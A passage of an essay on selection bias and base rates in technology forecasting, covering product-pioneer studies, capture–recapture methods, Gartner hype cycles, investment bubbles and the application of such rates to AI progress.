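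The 47% is probably too low as a failure rate for all new products, because Golder and Tellis chose only well-established kinds of product and so left out pioneers of things the public never wanted. It may be too high as a measure of commercial failure. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported a critic's objection that many start-ups go out of business by selling themselves at a profit, and Golder and Tellis accepted that some failed pioneers may have made good money. They also date the first sale of a microwave oven to Amana in 1966, although Raytheon had sold refrigerator-sized ovens to large kitchens many years earlier. That choice makes sense for a study of consumer goods, but it makes Amana the pioneer instead of Raytheon.

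### What selection does to causal claims

A list with too few failures can also mislead people about why things succeed. Geddes found that labour repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries alone, compared with 7% in her wider sample.

A list that includes at least some failures can still support a comparison between groups, depending on how those failures came to be listed. Suppose that 20% of publicly funded technologies succeed and 10% of the others do, and that successes are eight times as likely as failures to be on the list in both groups. The list will show success rates of 67% and 47%. Both are far too high, but the odds of success are still 2.25 times as high for publicly funded technologies as for the others, as in the full population.

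Now suppose that public funding leaves written records, so that 30% of publicly funded failures get onto the list instead of 10%. The list will show a success rate of 40% for publicly funded technologies and 47% for the others. A surveyor who trusted the list would conclude that public funding lowered the success rate, when in fact it doubled it.

Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's argument that foreign military threats help to cause revolutions. Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, and had used contrasting cases for some steps of her argument but not for this one. Geddes picked nine Latin American countries that had the social structures Skocpol considered necessary, and looked for lost wars in which the country was invaded or gave up territory. She found seven defeats with no revolution in the next twenty years, one defeat followed by a revolution, and two revolutions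 without a defeat. She didn't claim to have disproved the theory, since she hadn't chosen the countries at random. But if every technology on a list of sudden jumps had military funding, a researcher should make the same check by counting the military projects that failed.

The choice of end date can have a similar effect. Geddes cites Albert Hirschman, who suggested that Chile's competing groups would eventually learn to stop pushing up prices. His data ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% to 5% and then risen to 10%. Later figures showed no sign of this learning. A researcher who chooses to study a technology because its last two data points look like a jump runs the same risk.

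Geddes still thought studies of selected cases were ideal for working out the details of how something happens and for suggesting causes, but they can't test those causes.

### Reweighting and bounds

A surveyor who knows s and f can easily correct the sample by reweighting it. If s is 80% and f is 10%, each listed success counts as 1.25 products and each listed failure as ten, which restores the original 100 successes and 900 failures.

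To estimate f, the surveyor needs another source that includes failures, such as an old exhibition catalogue. They could take 100 failed products from it and check how many appear in the encyclopedia they want to correct. If they find ten, f is about 10%, but with so few cases it could plausibly be anything from 5% to 18%. An observed success rate of 47% would then correspond to a true rate between one in twenty and one in six. The method also assumes that failures in the catalogue are as likely to appear in the encyclopedia as other failures, which is doubtful if exhibitors were unusually good at publicity.

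Another kind of reweighting corrects the mix of cases. In Golder and Tellis's data, 12 of 18 pioneers of durable goods failed, compared with 5 of 18 pioneers of nondurable goods. If durable goods make up 80% of the population that a forecaster cares about, instead of half as in the sample, reweighting raises the estimated failure rate from 47% to 59%. This works only if the sample represents each group accurately. If failed pioneers of durable goods are missing, the failure rate for that group is too low, and reweighting doesn't correct it.

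When a surveyor knows how many outcomes are missing but not what they were, they can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. Golder and Tellis had another 14 products, including soap and paper, that were too old for them to identify the first seller. If all 14 pioneers survived, the failure rate across the 50 products is 34%, and if all failed, it is 62%. The true rate is probably nearer 62%, since Golder and Tellis thought these pioneers had probably failed.

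These bounds require a count of the missing cases. Without one, a surveyor can put limits on the ratio of s to f. Someone who is confident that successes are between one and twenty times as likely as failures to be listed can turn an observed 47% into a range of 4% to 47%. That range is wide, but it rules out a success rate above one half. The upper limit does not hold if failures are more likely to be listed than successes, as may be the case among large public projects.

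### Counting what neither list contains

Two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both of them miss. Suppose that one encyclopedia has 50 technologies and another has 40, with 20 in both. The second encyclopedia contains 20 of the first one's 50 technologies, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all technologies, there must be 100:

estimated total = 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100

The two encyclopedias contain 70 different technologies between them, so 30 are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals by marking the ones they caught and checking how many in the next catch had marks. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 99, with a 95% margin of error of about 22.

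Researchers have similarly used an ecological model to estimate how much medieval literature has been lost. According to Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?*, they estimated that the 3,648 surviving documents were 9% of the original manuscripts, but that 68% of the works had survived. The percentages differ because a work is lost only when every copy is gone. The choice of unit, here manuscripts or works, therefore matters as much for counting missing cases as for counting known ones.

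*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands between 2003 and 2016*, which used two patient databases, lists four conditions for the two-list method. For technologies, they would mean something like this:

- Both lists must cover the same clearly defined population. A list of weapons and a list of medical devices would hardly overlap, and the estimate would be absurdly high.
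- The surveyor must be able to match entries. If one list says "radio" and the other says "wireless", a missed match also raises the estimate.
- Neither compiler should have relied on the other's list.
- Every technology must have the same chance as any other of getting onto a given list.

The last two conditions are the hardest to meet. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway, where a doctor who examines someone killed at work may learn from the police or labour inspectors that the death was work-related, and then record it as such. The same death therefore tends to appear in several registers. Encyclopedia editors read each other too, but even if they didn't, fame would cause the same problem. Suppose that there are really 200 technologies, 40 famous and 160 obscure, and that the compilers work independently:

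| | Total | On first list | On second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Obscure | 160 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

The lists again contain 50 and 40 technologies, with 20 on both, so the estimate is still 100, half the true number. Under the formula, a large overlap implies that the compilers found most of the technologies, but here the lists overlap so much because both compilers had heard of the famous ones.

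Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals, 40 and 160. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses a more general version of this idea, in which two lists need to be independent only among cases with the same recorded traits. Fame is hard to record, but success may be easier. If the famous technologies were the successes and the obscure ones the failures, 36 of the 70 known technologies succeeded, or 51%. The separate estimates give the true rate of 20%.

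But the corrected figure is fragile because the estimate for failures depends on only two shared entries. With one shared entry the success rate would be 11%, and with three it would be 27%. Failures usually have the least overlap, even though they are the cases a surveyor most needs to estimate.

If the surveyor can't record whatever makes the lists overlap, they can still put limits on it. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, did this for the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels. They used the odds ratio, which is the odds of being on the second list for cases on the first, divided by the same odds for cases not on it. If the lists are independent, the ratio is 1. For lists of 50 and 40 with 20 shared, the formula becomes:

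estimated total = 70 + 30 × odds ratio

A surveyor who thinks the odds ratio is between 1 and 3 would therefore report 100 to 160 technologies. In the example with famous technologies, the odds ratio is about 4.3, so this range would miss the true 200. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) estimated a casualty count under a range of assumptions. Assuming slight dependence between the lists hardly changed the estimate, but assuming strong dependence raised it a lot.

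A third list can help, since two lists alone contain no information about how they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three for this reason, although only one of the studies it reviewed had used three. But three encyclopedias could easily favour the same famous technologies, and Sun and colleagues point out that some assumption about dependence is always necessary with any number of lists. Adding lists also cannot reveal technologies that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

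### A worked survey

Starting from a good list is usually better than repairing a bad one. Suppose someone wants to know what share of new machines are still on sale after twenty years. They could use the catalogue of a trade exhibition from more than twenty years ago, because the organisers printed it before anyone knew which machines would last. The figures below are invented.

The surveyor writes the rules before looking up any outcomes. To be included, a machine must do something that earlier machines on sale couldn't do, so improved versions of older machines don't count. It succeeds if some company still sells that kind of machine for the same purpose twenty years later. The surveyor also merges duplicate entries, since a machine with three entries would otherwise have three times the chance of selection. That leaves 3,000 entries, too many to investigate properly, so the surveyor draws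 400 at random, as Geddes recommends for large populations.

Two people separately decide which of the 400 qualify, without knowing the outcomes. Two others look up the outcomes, and a fifth person settles disagreements. Raters will agree on some machines by chance. If each called a random 25% of machines successes, they would agree 62.5% of the time, so agreement on 80% of machines is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

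Raters' mistakes don't cancel out either. If they misjudge one success in ten and one failure in ten, a true success rate of 10% will appear as 18%, because there are nine times as many failures as successes to misjudge.

Golder and Tellis's rules for evidence would help here. They asked whether a source could know the facts, had no stake in them, had a reputation for accuracy and agreed with another source. They also preferred accounts from the time. In 1965, a financial magazine called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", a description most people today would guess was of McDonald's.

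The surveyor then publishes a count of every machine, including the ones they left out:

| Result of the search | Machines |
|---|---|
| Drawn from the catalogue | 400 |
| Excluded because they weren't machines | 20 |
| Excluded as improved versions | 60 |
| Qualified, and still on sale | 60 |
| Qualified, and no longer on sale | 180 |
| Qualified, but untraced | 80 |

The 80 untraced machines are the biggest problem, since failures are probably harder to trace. The surveyor picks 20 of these machines at random and searches much harder, by visiting archives and writing to former employees. Suppose this settles all 20 cases and two are still on sale. That suggests about eight successes among the 80, and a total of 68 out of 320. The search has to settle nearly all of the 20, or the surveyor will still have to guess about the hardest cases.

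| Rule | Share still on sale |
|---|---|
| Leave out untraced machines | 25% |
| Count them all as failures | 19% |
| Count them all as successes | 44% |
| Estimate them from the 20 hard searches | 21% |
| The same, but include improved versions | 26% |

The last figure assumes that 30 of the 60 improved versions are still on sale. Random sampling makes the 21% uncertain by five or six percentage points in either direction. The 21% also covers only exhibited machines, so it excludes any whose makers kept them secret or couldn't afford a stand. A second survey from a different kind of list, such as patents, would give some idea of how much that matters. Because the surveyor has published the counts, a reader who thinks improved versions should qualify can use the 26% without repeating the work.

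## How often do technologies hailed as transformative fade?

To estimate how often hyped technologies fade, researchers need a source that predates the outcomes, such as the trade catalogue in the worked survey. A technology counts as hyped if a dated record shows that people widely expected it to be transformative before they knew the outcome. It has faded if it failed a stated test of adoption or sales by a stated date. For example, anyone with a household survey could check whether fewer than one home in ten had a 3D printer by 2025, whereas the claim that "home 3D printing was a fad" is too vague to check.

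Lists compiled in hindsight can't give the rate at which hyped technologies fade. Every technology on a list of famous flops has faded, and none on a list of inventions that changed the world has. Combining the two kinds of list doesn't help much, because people remember successes more easily than failures, which inflates the success rate, as it did in the historian's list of products.

Hindsight also changes which technologies people believe were hyped. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes the investor Michael Mullany, who thinks we tend to recall that technologies in use today were overhyped at first and then recovered. If he is right, people will wrongly count some steady successes as hyped technologies. Searching for forgotten failures won't correct this error, because only records from the time can show whether anyone was excited about those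 successes.

### The year 2000, as seen from 1967

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, a research group, published such a record with Anthony Wiener in 1967. Their book *The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. The list is dated and sets a deadline, and Kahn and Wiener couldn't have left out the failures because they didn't yet know which innovations would fail.

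For Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of eight experts rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable forecast that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, and a 3 meant one that hadn't come true but still might. A 4 meant that the forecast was wrong, and a 5 meant that it left the panellist wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts met this threshold.

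The averaging rule can fail a forecast that nearly all the panellists thought had come true. If seven of the eight rate it 2 and the other rates it 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. The rule can also pass a forecast that half the panel thinks hasn't happened, since four 1s and four 3s average exactly 2. The panellists disagreed a lot about how many of the forecasts had come true. Muehlhauser had no access to the individual ratings, but guessed that combining them differently wouldn't have changed the overall picture much. This seems plausible, since Albright likewise puts the share of forecasts that didn't occur in the twentieth century at more than 55–60%.

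But a technology that never occurred hasn't faded in quite the same way as one that people tried and gave up. Human hibernation, which was among the worst-rated forecasts, never became something that anyone could buy. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that people didn't want them. Both count as failures if the question is whether a confident forecast came true. If the question is whether a working technology will find users, hibernation shouldn't be in the count at all. (Self-service checkouts have become common since Kay wrote, so a panel today might also hesitate over the grocery stores.)

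Kahn and Wiener's list also divides technologies unevenly. Hibernation has two entries, one for hours or days and one for months or years, and both are among the four worst-rated forecasts. Lasers and related devices have a single entry, among the four best-rated, that covers eight uses, from welding to communication. If Kahn and Wiener had given hibernation one entry and each successful use of lasers its own, the list would have a higher success rate, even though the technologies' actual outcomes would be the same.

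The other three of the four best-rated forecasts were for cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. Kay thought that someone projecting past progress forward in 1966 would have underestimated progress only in electronics. They would have greatly overestimated it in new materials, transport and drugs. The average of 45% therefore probably hides large differences between fields, and a list that also covers undersea colonies is a poor source for a rate specific to computing.

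It is also debatable whether all 100 innovations were hyped. Kahn and Wiener included an innovation if "a responsible opinion can be found" to argue that it was very likely, a test that a single enthusiastic expert could satisfy. They added that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates themselves. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought each of those had a good chance. Muehlhauser leans towards the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That is a probability between one in six and five in six. Each of the 100 more likely innovations must then have had a probability above five in six, so Kahn and Wiener would have expected at least 83 of them to arrive.

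Muehlhauser argues convincingly that two prominent futurists had high expectations, although the book also denies trying to predict any particular part of the future. He doesn't show that the public or the business world shared those expectations, and widely hyped technologies could fare differently from those that only a few specialists had noticed.

Albright's use of outside judges matters because forecasters tend to give themselves better marks. The futurist Andy Hines, who found Albright's result sobering, reports about 67% accuracy for himself and his colleagues, and the same for Edward Cornish, the editor of a futurist magazine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right and only 3% wrong. These were different predictions, perhaps easier ones, so the gap between 45% and 78% doesn't measure how generously forecasters grade themselves.

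*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) gives a similar answer for a different period. It compared Americans' predictions about technology with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. This is a generous test, because it gives credit for unfinished progress and the predictions had had at least 35 years to come true. But the sample also includes predictions that things would stay the same, and predictions about the effects of technology, which were less accurate than those about the technology itself. The rate for new technologies alone could therefore be somewhat better than the overall rate. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field made no difference, so restricting a survey to specialists' forecasts might not change the result much.

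### Following technologies through Gartner's charts

Unlike Kahn and Wiener, who made one list, the American research and advisory firm Gartner has published a new one, the Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, every year since 1995. Its analysts place each technology on a curve of expectations over time. The curve rises from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in mainstream use.

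The charts are an attractive source because each one records expectations in a particular year. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, the analysts also look for signs that many people share those expectations, using stock market activity, media mentions and enquiries from clients. These signs are better evidence of what was "widely expected" than the opinions of two futurists.

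Mullany reviewed the old hype cycle charts after finding that apparently nobody else had. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), which reprints the start of his article, gives examples from the first chart. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped noticing it. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed nearly ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

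Mullany examined every chart from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology doesn't follow the cycle. A technology can depart from the cycle by failing or by going steadily from invention to widespread use, so his finding doesn't show how many technologies ended up in use.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended his work by estimating how many technologies recovered. It concluded that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of invention, excitement, disappointment and widespread adoption. It estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough don't recover.

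These estimates have different denominators, so combining them gives an estimate of the share of all the technologies that entered the trough. If the technologies that recovered from the trough are the same ones that completed the cycle, they make up 20% of all the technologies and 40% of those that entered the trough, so half of all the technologies entered it (20% ÷ 40% = 50%).

| Path | Share of all technologies |
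|---|---|
| Fell into the trough and recovered | 20% |
| Fell into the trough and didn't recover | 30% |
| Never fell into the trough | 50% |

The last row includes technologies like cloud computing, which The Economist describes as having grown with neither euphoria nor a bust, and may also include some that people lost interest in before they caused much excitement. If every technology in that row succeeded, 30% faded overall, and if none did, 80% faded. Concluding that four-fifths fail because only a fifth complete the cycle therefore assumes that no technology in the last row succeeded.

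Six in ten is the more relevant estimate for hyped technologies, because a technology must raise people's hopes before it can disappoint them. The estimate leaves out technologies that went straight from hype to widespread use, as well as any that vanished from the charts directly after the peak. Including the first group would lower the rate, while including the second would raise it.

However, Gartner's Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that a hype cycle can last from 10 to 30 years, and that customer relationship management, a way of keeping track of clients, took about 20. A technology that Gartner first listed in 2015 could therefore look like a failure in 2024 while still recovering at a normal pace.

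To see how large this effect could be, suppose that every technology eventually completes the cycle, and that the time it takes is equally likely to be anything between 10 and 30 years. Suppose also that Gartner adds the same number of technologies every year for thirty years. At the end of that period, none of the technologies added in the last ten years will have completed the cycle, and only some of the older ones will have. The total will be a third, even though the true failure rate is zero. The real failure rate is not close to zero, since many of the old entries plainly did disappear. But if a survey could have found at most about a third, a figure of one-fifth is weaker evidence that most technologies fail.

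A surveyor can avoid this by following technologies from the same chart for the same length of time. For example, they could take everything at the peak in 2000 and check what was in use by 2020, then do the same for 2001 and 2021. But this method excludes the most recent technologies, which people usually care about most.

The academic studies of the charts cover an even shorter period. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examines Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which contain 46 technologies. Seven annual charts can't follow any technology through a full ten-year cycle. Steinert and Leifer were more interested in whether Gartner's placements were sound. They compared the placements of tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner type of coal plant with the number of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised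 Gartner's approach and wanted it to base its placements on a mathematical model instead.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies in its reports. The two studies share an author and both rely on Gartner's records, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Their criticism matters for the rates above because anyone relying on Gartner for both the hype and the recovery has no independent check on either. The Economist quotes Ethan Mollick, of the University of Pennsylvania, similarly complaining that data based on "vibes" can't settle much. Taking the hype from Gartner's charts and the outcome from sales figures would be safer.

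### Entries that vanish or change their names

Many technologies leave the charts partway along the curve, and it is often unclear why. One reason is limited space. TechRepublic's *Gartner identifies 25 emerging technologies in its 2022 hype cycle* notes that Gartner chose those 25 from more than 2,000 technologies and frameworks that it profiles each year. Gartner similarly describes its 2025 chart as a short list of "must-know" technologies from about 2,000. A technology can therefore lose its place because another looks more interesting to clients that year. TechRepublic adds that Gartner continued to track the technologies dropped from the 2021 chart in its other hype cycles, and that it had retired some and updated the profiles of others.

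Suppose that 35 of 100 technologies reach the plateau, 20 clearly fail and 45 disappear before reaching it. The share that faded is 65% if the surveyor counts every disappearance as a failure and 20% if they count none. With a gap this wide, the treatment of the missing entries could easily matter more than anything else in the survey. The only real solution is to find out what happened to the 45.

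Renaming causes a different error, because a technology that continues under a new name can be counted as having disappeared. BigDATAwire's *Gartner Shuffles the Technology Deck with Latest ‘Hype Cycle’ Report* (2021) noted that two entries from 2020, "digital twin of the person" and "citizen twin", were gone, and that a new entry, "digital humans", appeared to have replaced them. "Composable applications" had also apparently replaced "composable enterprise". Whether these are new technologies or new names for old ones is a matter of judgment, but a count by name will record three disappearances and two arrivals.

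Counting a renamed technology as two technologies raises the apparent failure rate. If 40 of 100 technologies fade, and Gartner renames 30 of the other 60 once, a researcher who counts each name as a technology will count 130. The 30 old names will look like failures, so 70 of the 130 will appear to have faded, or 54% instead of 40%.

The meaning of a technology's name can also change. In 2023, Gartner had "cloud AI services" on the slope of enlightenment, apparently on the way to mainstream use. A year later it moved them back to the bottom of the trough. Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) quotes Gartner's explanation that many new services based on generative AI had entered the market, and customers were having trouble with their reliability and cost. The older services hadn't necessarily got worse. Researchers would have counted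 cloud AI services as a recovery if their survey ended in 2023, but as a disappointment if it ended in 2024.

Some entries are hardly technologies. The 2022 chart includes "dynamic risk governance" and "minimum viable architecture", which are closer to ways of running a business. BigDATAwire's list of entries that Gartner dropped in 2021 includes "social distancing technologies", which presumably depended on the pandemic. If labels like these don't last as long as machines do, including them raises the apparent failure rate. Most definitions of a technology discussed earlier would exclude some of them, but each exclusion would need a reason that didn't depend on whether the entry later faded.

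The charts also miss some of the hype about technologies that succeeded. The writer David Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared on them in 2006, on the slope of enlightenment, without ever having been at the peak. Yet people had been excited about smartphones for years. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern recalls frequently reading in the 1990s and early 2000s about how amazing a good smartphone would be. A surveyor who includes only technologies that Gartner placed at the peak would therefore leave out one of the most successful products of the period.

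Gartner's charts would allow a fairer test because they estimate how long each technology will take to reach the plateau, from less than two years to more than ten. A researcher could use these estimates as deadlines. If Gartner expected a technology to reach the plateau within five years, the researcher would check whether it was in widespread use five years later. This would test the optimism of the time, although a technology that arrived in year six would count as a failure. Gartner also labels technologies it expects to fail "obsolete before plateau", as SmartData Collective explained in an article on the 2012 chart, but the label is a forecast, so counting how often it appears would not show how many technologies actually failed.

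### Bubbles are a different outcome

A stock market crash does not prove that a technology was a fad, though people sometimes treat it as proof. In an investment bubble, the share prices of companies connected with a technology rise far above what their profits can support, and then collapse. Investors lose money in the collapse whether or not the technology fades.

Railways are the clearest case of a technology that outlasted its investment bubble. In the nineteenth century, British investors, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, created a bubble in railway shares. According to The Economist, after the crash the companies used the capital they had raised to build lines across the country. Most of the world's rich countries still depend on railways, so they have not faded by any reasonable test of adoption. The internet also outlasted the crash of 2000, which led to the failure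 of 135 large internet companies. Telecoms firms had by then spent billions on fibre-optic cables, which became the basis of today's network.

In these cases, the bubble may have helped the technology spread by paying for equipment that more careful investors would have refused to fund. Gwern suggests that in many bubbles, investors were entirely right about the future but wrong about the timing. For example, someone who bought shares in an online pet shop in 1999 because everyone would eventually shop online lost their money even though their prediction was correct.

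A technology can also fade without a bubble. Bauer's cargo raft failed because nobody would pay to equip the ports, and investors never bid up its price. So a count of bubbles would include some technologies that spread and miss some that faded.

Even a survey that only wants to know how often new technologies cause bubbles has to choose which innovations to include and what to call a bubble. Consider 50 innovations, of which only 20 had companies on the stock market whose value depended mainly on the innovation. Of these 20, suppose that 12 saw share prices double and then halve within a few years, and that in six of the 12 prices fell by at least 80%. The figures are invented, but they show how much room there is for disagreement:

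| What counts as a bubble | Share of all 50 innovations | Share of the 20 with listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Prices double, then halve | 24% | 60% |
| Prices double, then fall by at least 80% | 12% | 30% |

Two researchers could study the same history without error and report bubble rates of 12% and 60% because they counted different innovations. Neither choice is obviously wrong. One reason to prefer the 20 innovations with publicly traded shares is that a stock market bubble can't form without shares to buy. But if investors are most eager to list companies in fields that already excite them, those 20 are also the innovations most prone to bubbles.

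The choice of innovations also matters for estimating how often success follows a crash. If a researcher samples only innovations that later became important, every bubble in the sample will come before a success. The sample would include railways and the internet but leave out a technology that attracted a lot of money, crashed and disappeared. It could show that bubbles are common among successful technologies, but not how often technologies succeed after a bubble, which is what a forecaster needs to know. The Economist's estimate that six in ten technologies never leave the trough is a rough indication, though a fall in expectations isn't always a fall in share prices.

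### Failures that came back

Whether the videophone counts as a failure depends on the date of the survey, as with the microwave oven. For decades, people cited it as a standard example of failure. Visitors saw one at the 1964 New York World's Fair, but it never replaced the telephone, and people said this was because nobody wanted to put on make-up before taking a call. In 2012, Gwern watched an aunt video chat on an iPhone with her daughter half a continent away, and concluded that the earlier videophones hadn't been good enough.

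| Technology | Early enthusiasm | If the survey ended in 2005 | If it ended in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videophone | 1964 World's Fair | Faded | In widespread use |
| Pocket computer with a touchscreen | Late 1980s | Faded, or at best late | In widespread use |
| Grocery delivery ordered online | 1990s | Faded after bankruptcies | Returning |

The second row comes partly from the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stewart Brand visited the lab in the 1980s and described its projects and its members' expectations in a 1988 book. Gwern reviewed the book about three decades later and found the predictions remarkably accurate. Much of what the researchers described, including fast internet connections and small mobile computers, had become part of ordinary life. But the people who made the predictions mostly didn't profit from them, because they were a few years too early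 or too late. Similarly, the investor Eric Jackson expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004, but was disappointed "over and over again" before they suddenly did.

Albright's panel also looked back after about three decades, and judged that fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had come true. The length of the window therefore can't explain why Gwern's verdict is so much more favourable. The subject probably explains part of the difference, since the Media Lab worked on computers and communication, where Kahn and Wiener's forecasts also did well. The method may explain some of the rest, because Gwern gives one reader's impression of a whole book without listing or scoring individual predictions. That makes it easy to credit vague predictions that turned out roughly right.

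Gwern's other examples of technologies that returned have a more serious limitation, because Gwern found them by starting from a successful company and looking for earlier companies that had tried the same thing. They include the food delivery services that succeeded after Webvan and Kozmo went bankrupt, and the fundraising site Patreon, which came after hundreds of failed attempts to get people to pay small sums online. These examples show that failed ideas can come back, and that a company's failure is poor evidence against its idea. They can't show how often failed ideas come back, since an idea that failed in 1990 and has never returned has no successful company to start from. Gwern recognises the general problem, and blames survivorship bias for our belief that the successes were bound to succeed.

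Later adoption can lower the share of hyped technologies that count as faded. Suppose people adopt 40 of 100 such technologies within ten years, and a tenth of the remainder in each later decade. The share not adopted would then fall from 60% after ten years to 54% after twenty.

| Years since the hype | Share that has faded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 30 | 49% |
| 50 | 39% |

Surveys of the same technologies after 20 and 50 years would give different answers about whether most hyped technologies fade. The model also assumes that a technology never fades once people have adopted it. If the test is whether a technology is still in use on a given date, a longer window can raise the share that has faded, because something better may have replaced it. Black-and-white television, for example, would have counted as adopted in 1960 but would count as faded today. Researchers should therefore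 say whether a technology has to succeed at some point before the deadline or be in use at the deadline.

It is also unclear whether the same technology came back. The videophone of 1964 was a separate device that needed special equipment at both ends, while the one that succeeded is a program on a phone that people already own. A surveyor who defines technologies by their purpose will say that the videophone returned after half a century, but one who defines them by the knowledge involved could reasonably say that it failed for good and a different technology succeeded. The same choice arises for virtual reality, which people foresaw in the 1950s, long before computers were remotely powerful enough. Gwern treats it as a single idea that attracted one group of pioneers after another. The Economist likewise counts AI as a single technology when it says that AI has been through several rounds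 of hype and despair.

The right window depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to found a company needs to know what happens within about ten years, because the money will run out. A government planning where to build power lines may care about the next thirty. Someone who only wants to know whether an idea is possible should wait as long as they can before judging, and give little weight to early commercial failures.

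### Is it more than half?

The surveys differ in nearly every respect that affects a base rate:

| Source | Where the cases came from | Test of success | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations that two futurists called very likely in 1967 | Panel's average rating | About 33 years | About 55% failed |
| Wise | American predictions from 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process | At least 35 years | More than half failed |
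| Mullany | Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 | Followed the hype cycle | Up to 16 years | More than half didn't |
| The Economist | Technologies that fell into Gartner's trough | Recovered | Varies | About 60% failed |
| The Economist | All the technologies it followed | Reached widespread use | Varies | Between 30% and 80% failed, by the calculation above |

Mullany's result doesn't belong in an estimate of failure, because many of the technologies that didn't follow the cycle may have succeeded. The other results suggest that somewhat more than half of hyped technologies fail to deliver within a few decades. The 55% and 60% figures are close partly by luck, because one is the share of forecasts that didn't come true and the other is the share of disappointing technologies that didn't recover.

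Several of the errors inflate the failure rate. Counting renamed technologies as failures makes the rate in Gartner's charts too high, as does ending the survey before slow technologies can recover. Six in ten may be about right if The Economist's analysts handled both problems well; otherwise the true figure is lower. Kahn and Wiener's list has a fixed deadline and no renaming, but it includes speculative ideas, such as hibernation, that never became products. Leaving those out would also lower the failure rate. The main bias in the other direction comes from omitting technologies that caused excitement but never made a list, since they probably did worse than those that futurists and analysts chose to include.

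These sources therefore support little more than a range of 30% to 80% for the share of hyped technologies that fade. When the deadline is about thirty years away, 50–60% is a reasonable starting guess. The guess should be higher for a ten-year deadline, since some technologies that eventually succeed will still look like failures by then, and it should probably be lower for computing and communications. The evidence is too weak to show that nearly all hyped technologies come to nothing, or that they nearly always recover eventually.

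## Which base rates have been applied to AI, and do they hold?

People have applied several base rates to AI, including the share of hyped technologies that fade. Others concern sudden jumps, how long ambitious research takes, effects on the economy, and how often people exaggerate the dangers of new technology. AI can belong to the populations behind all of these rates, since it is a technology, a field of research and something that many people fear. But each rate comes from different cases, so one may hold for AI while another doesn't.

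### From 10% to 30%

Sempere ended his survey of 50 technologies with an estimate for AI. He had estimated that a technology has about a 10% chance of ever having a large, robust discontinuity, and that those that do have one have a yearly chance of about 1%. For AI he raised these figures to about 30% and 2%, which raised the overall yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6%. He said he relied on his experience as a forecaster rather than a principled method, and that more thought might change the estimate substantially.

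The 10% describes the technologies on a Wikipedia list, but the 30% doesn't describe any population, so nobody can check it by recounting cases. Going from 10% to 30% nearly quadruples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:7. To justify that, Sempere would need evidence that is about four times as likely to appear if AI is a technology that jumps as it would be otherwise.

The only evidence he mentioned was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and he called it only "maybe" a discontinuity. One reader objected that OpenAI had noticed language models improving predictably with size and built a larger one to see whether the pattern continued, which it did. Another replied that a model could be on trend at predicting text and still be a jump in something more important, such as reasoning or writing code, but doubted that GPT-3 was one. This evidence seems too weak to justify multiplying the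 odds by four.

Sempere's rate also covers a technology's whole history, and AI was already 64 years old in 2020. Suppose that 10% of technologies are the kind that jump, and that these have a 1% chance of their first jump each year. Such a technology has a 53% chance of going 64 years without one. If AI had no jump in that time, the chance that it is the jumping kind falls from 10% to about 5.5%. With starting values of 30% and 2% a year, it falls to about 11%. Sempere may have meant his 30% to cover only the future, in which case he had already allowed for this, but the 10% still needs the correction when it is applied to a technology that is decades old.

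### How long do ambitious goals take?

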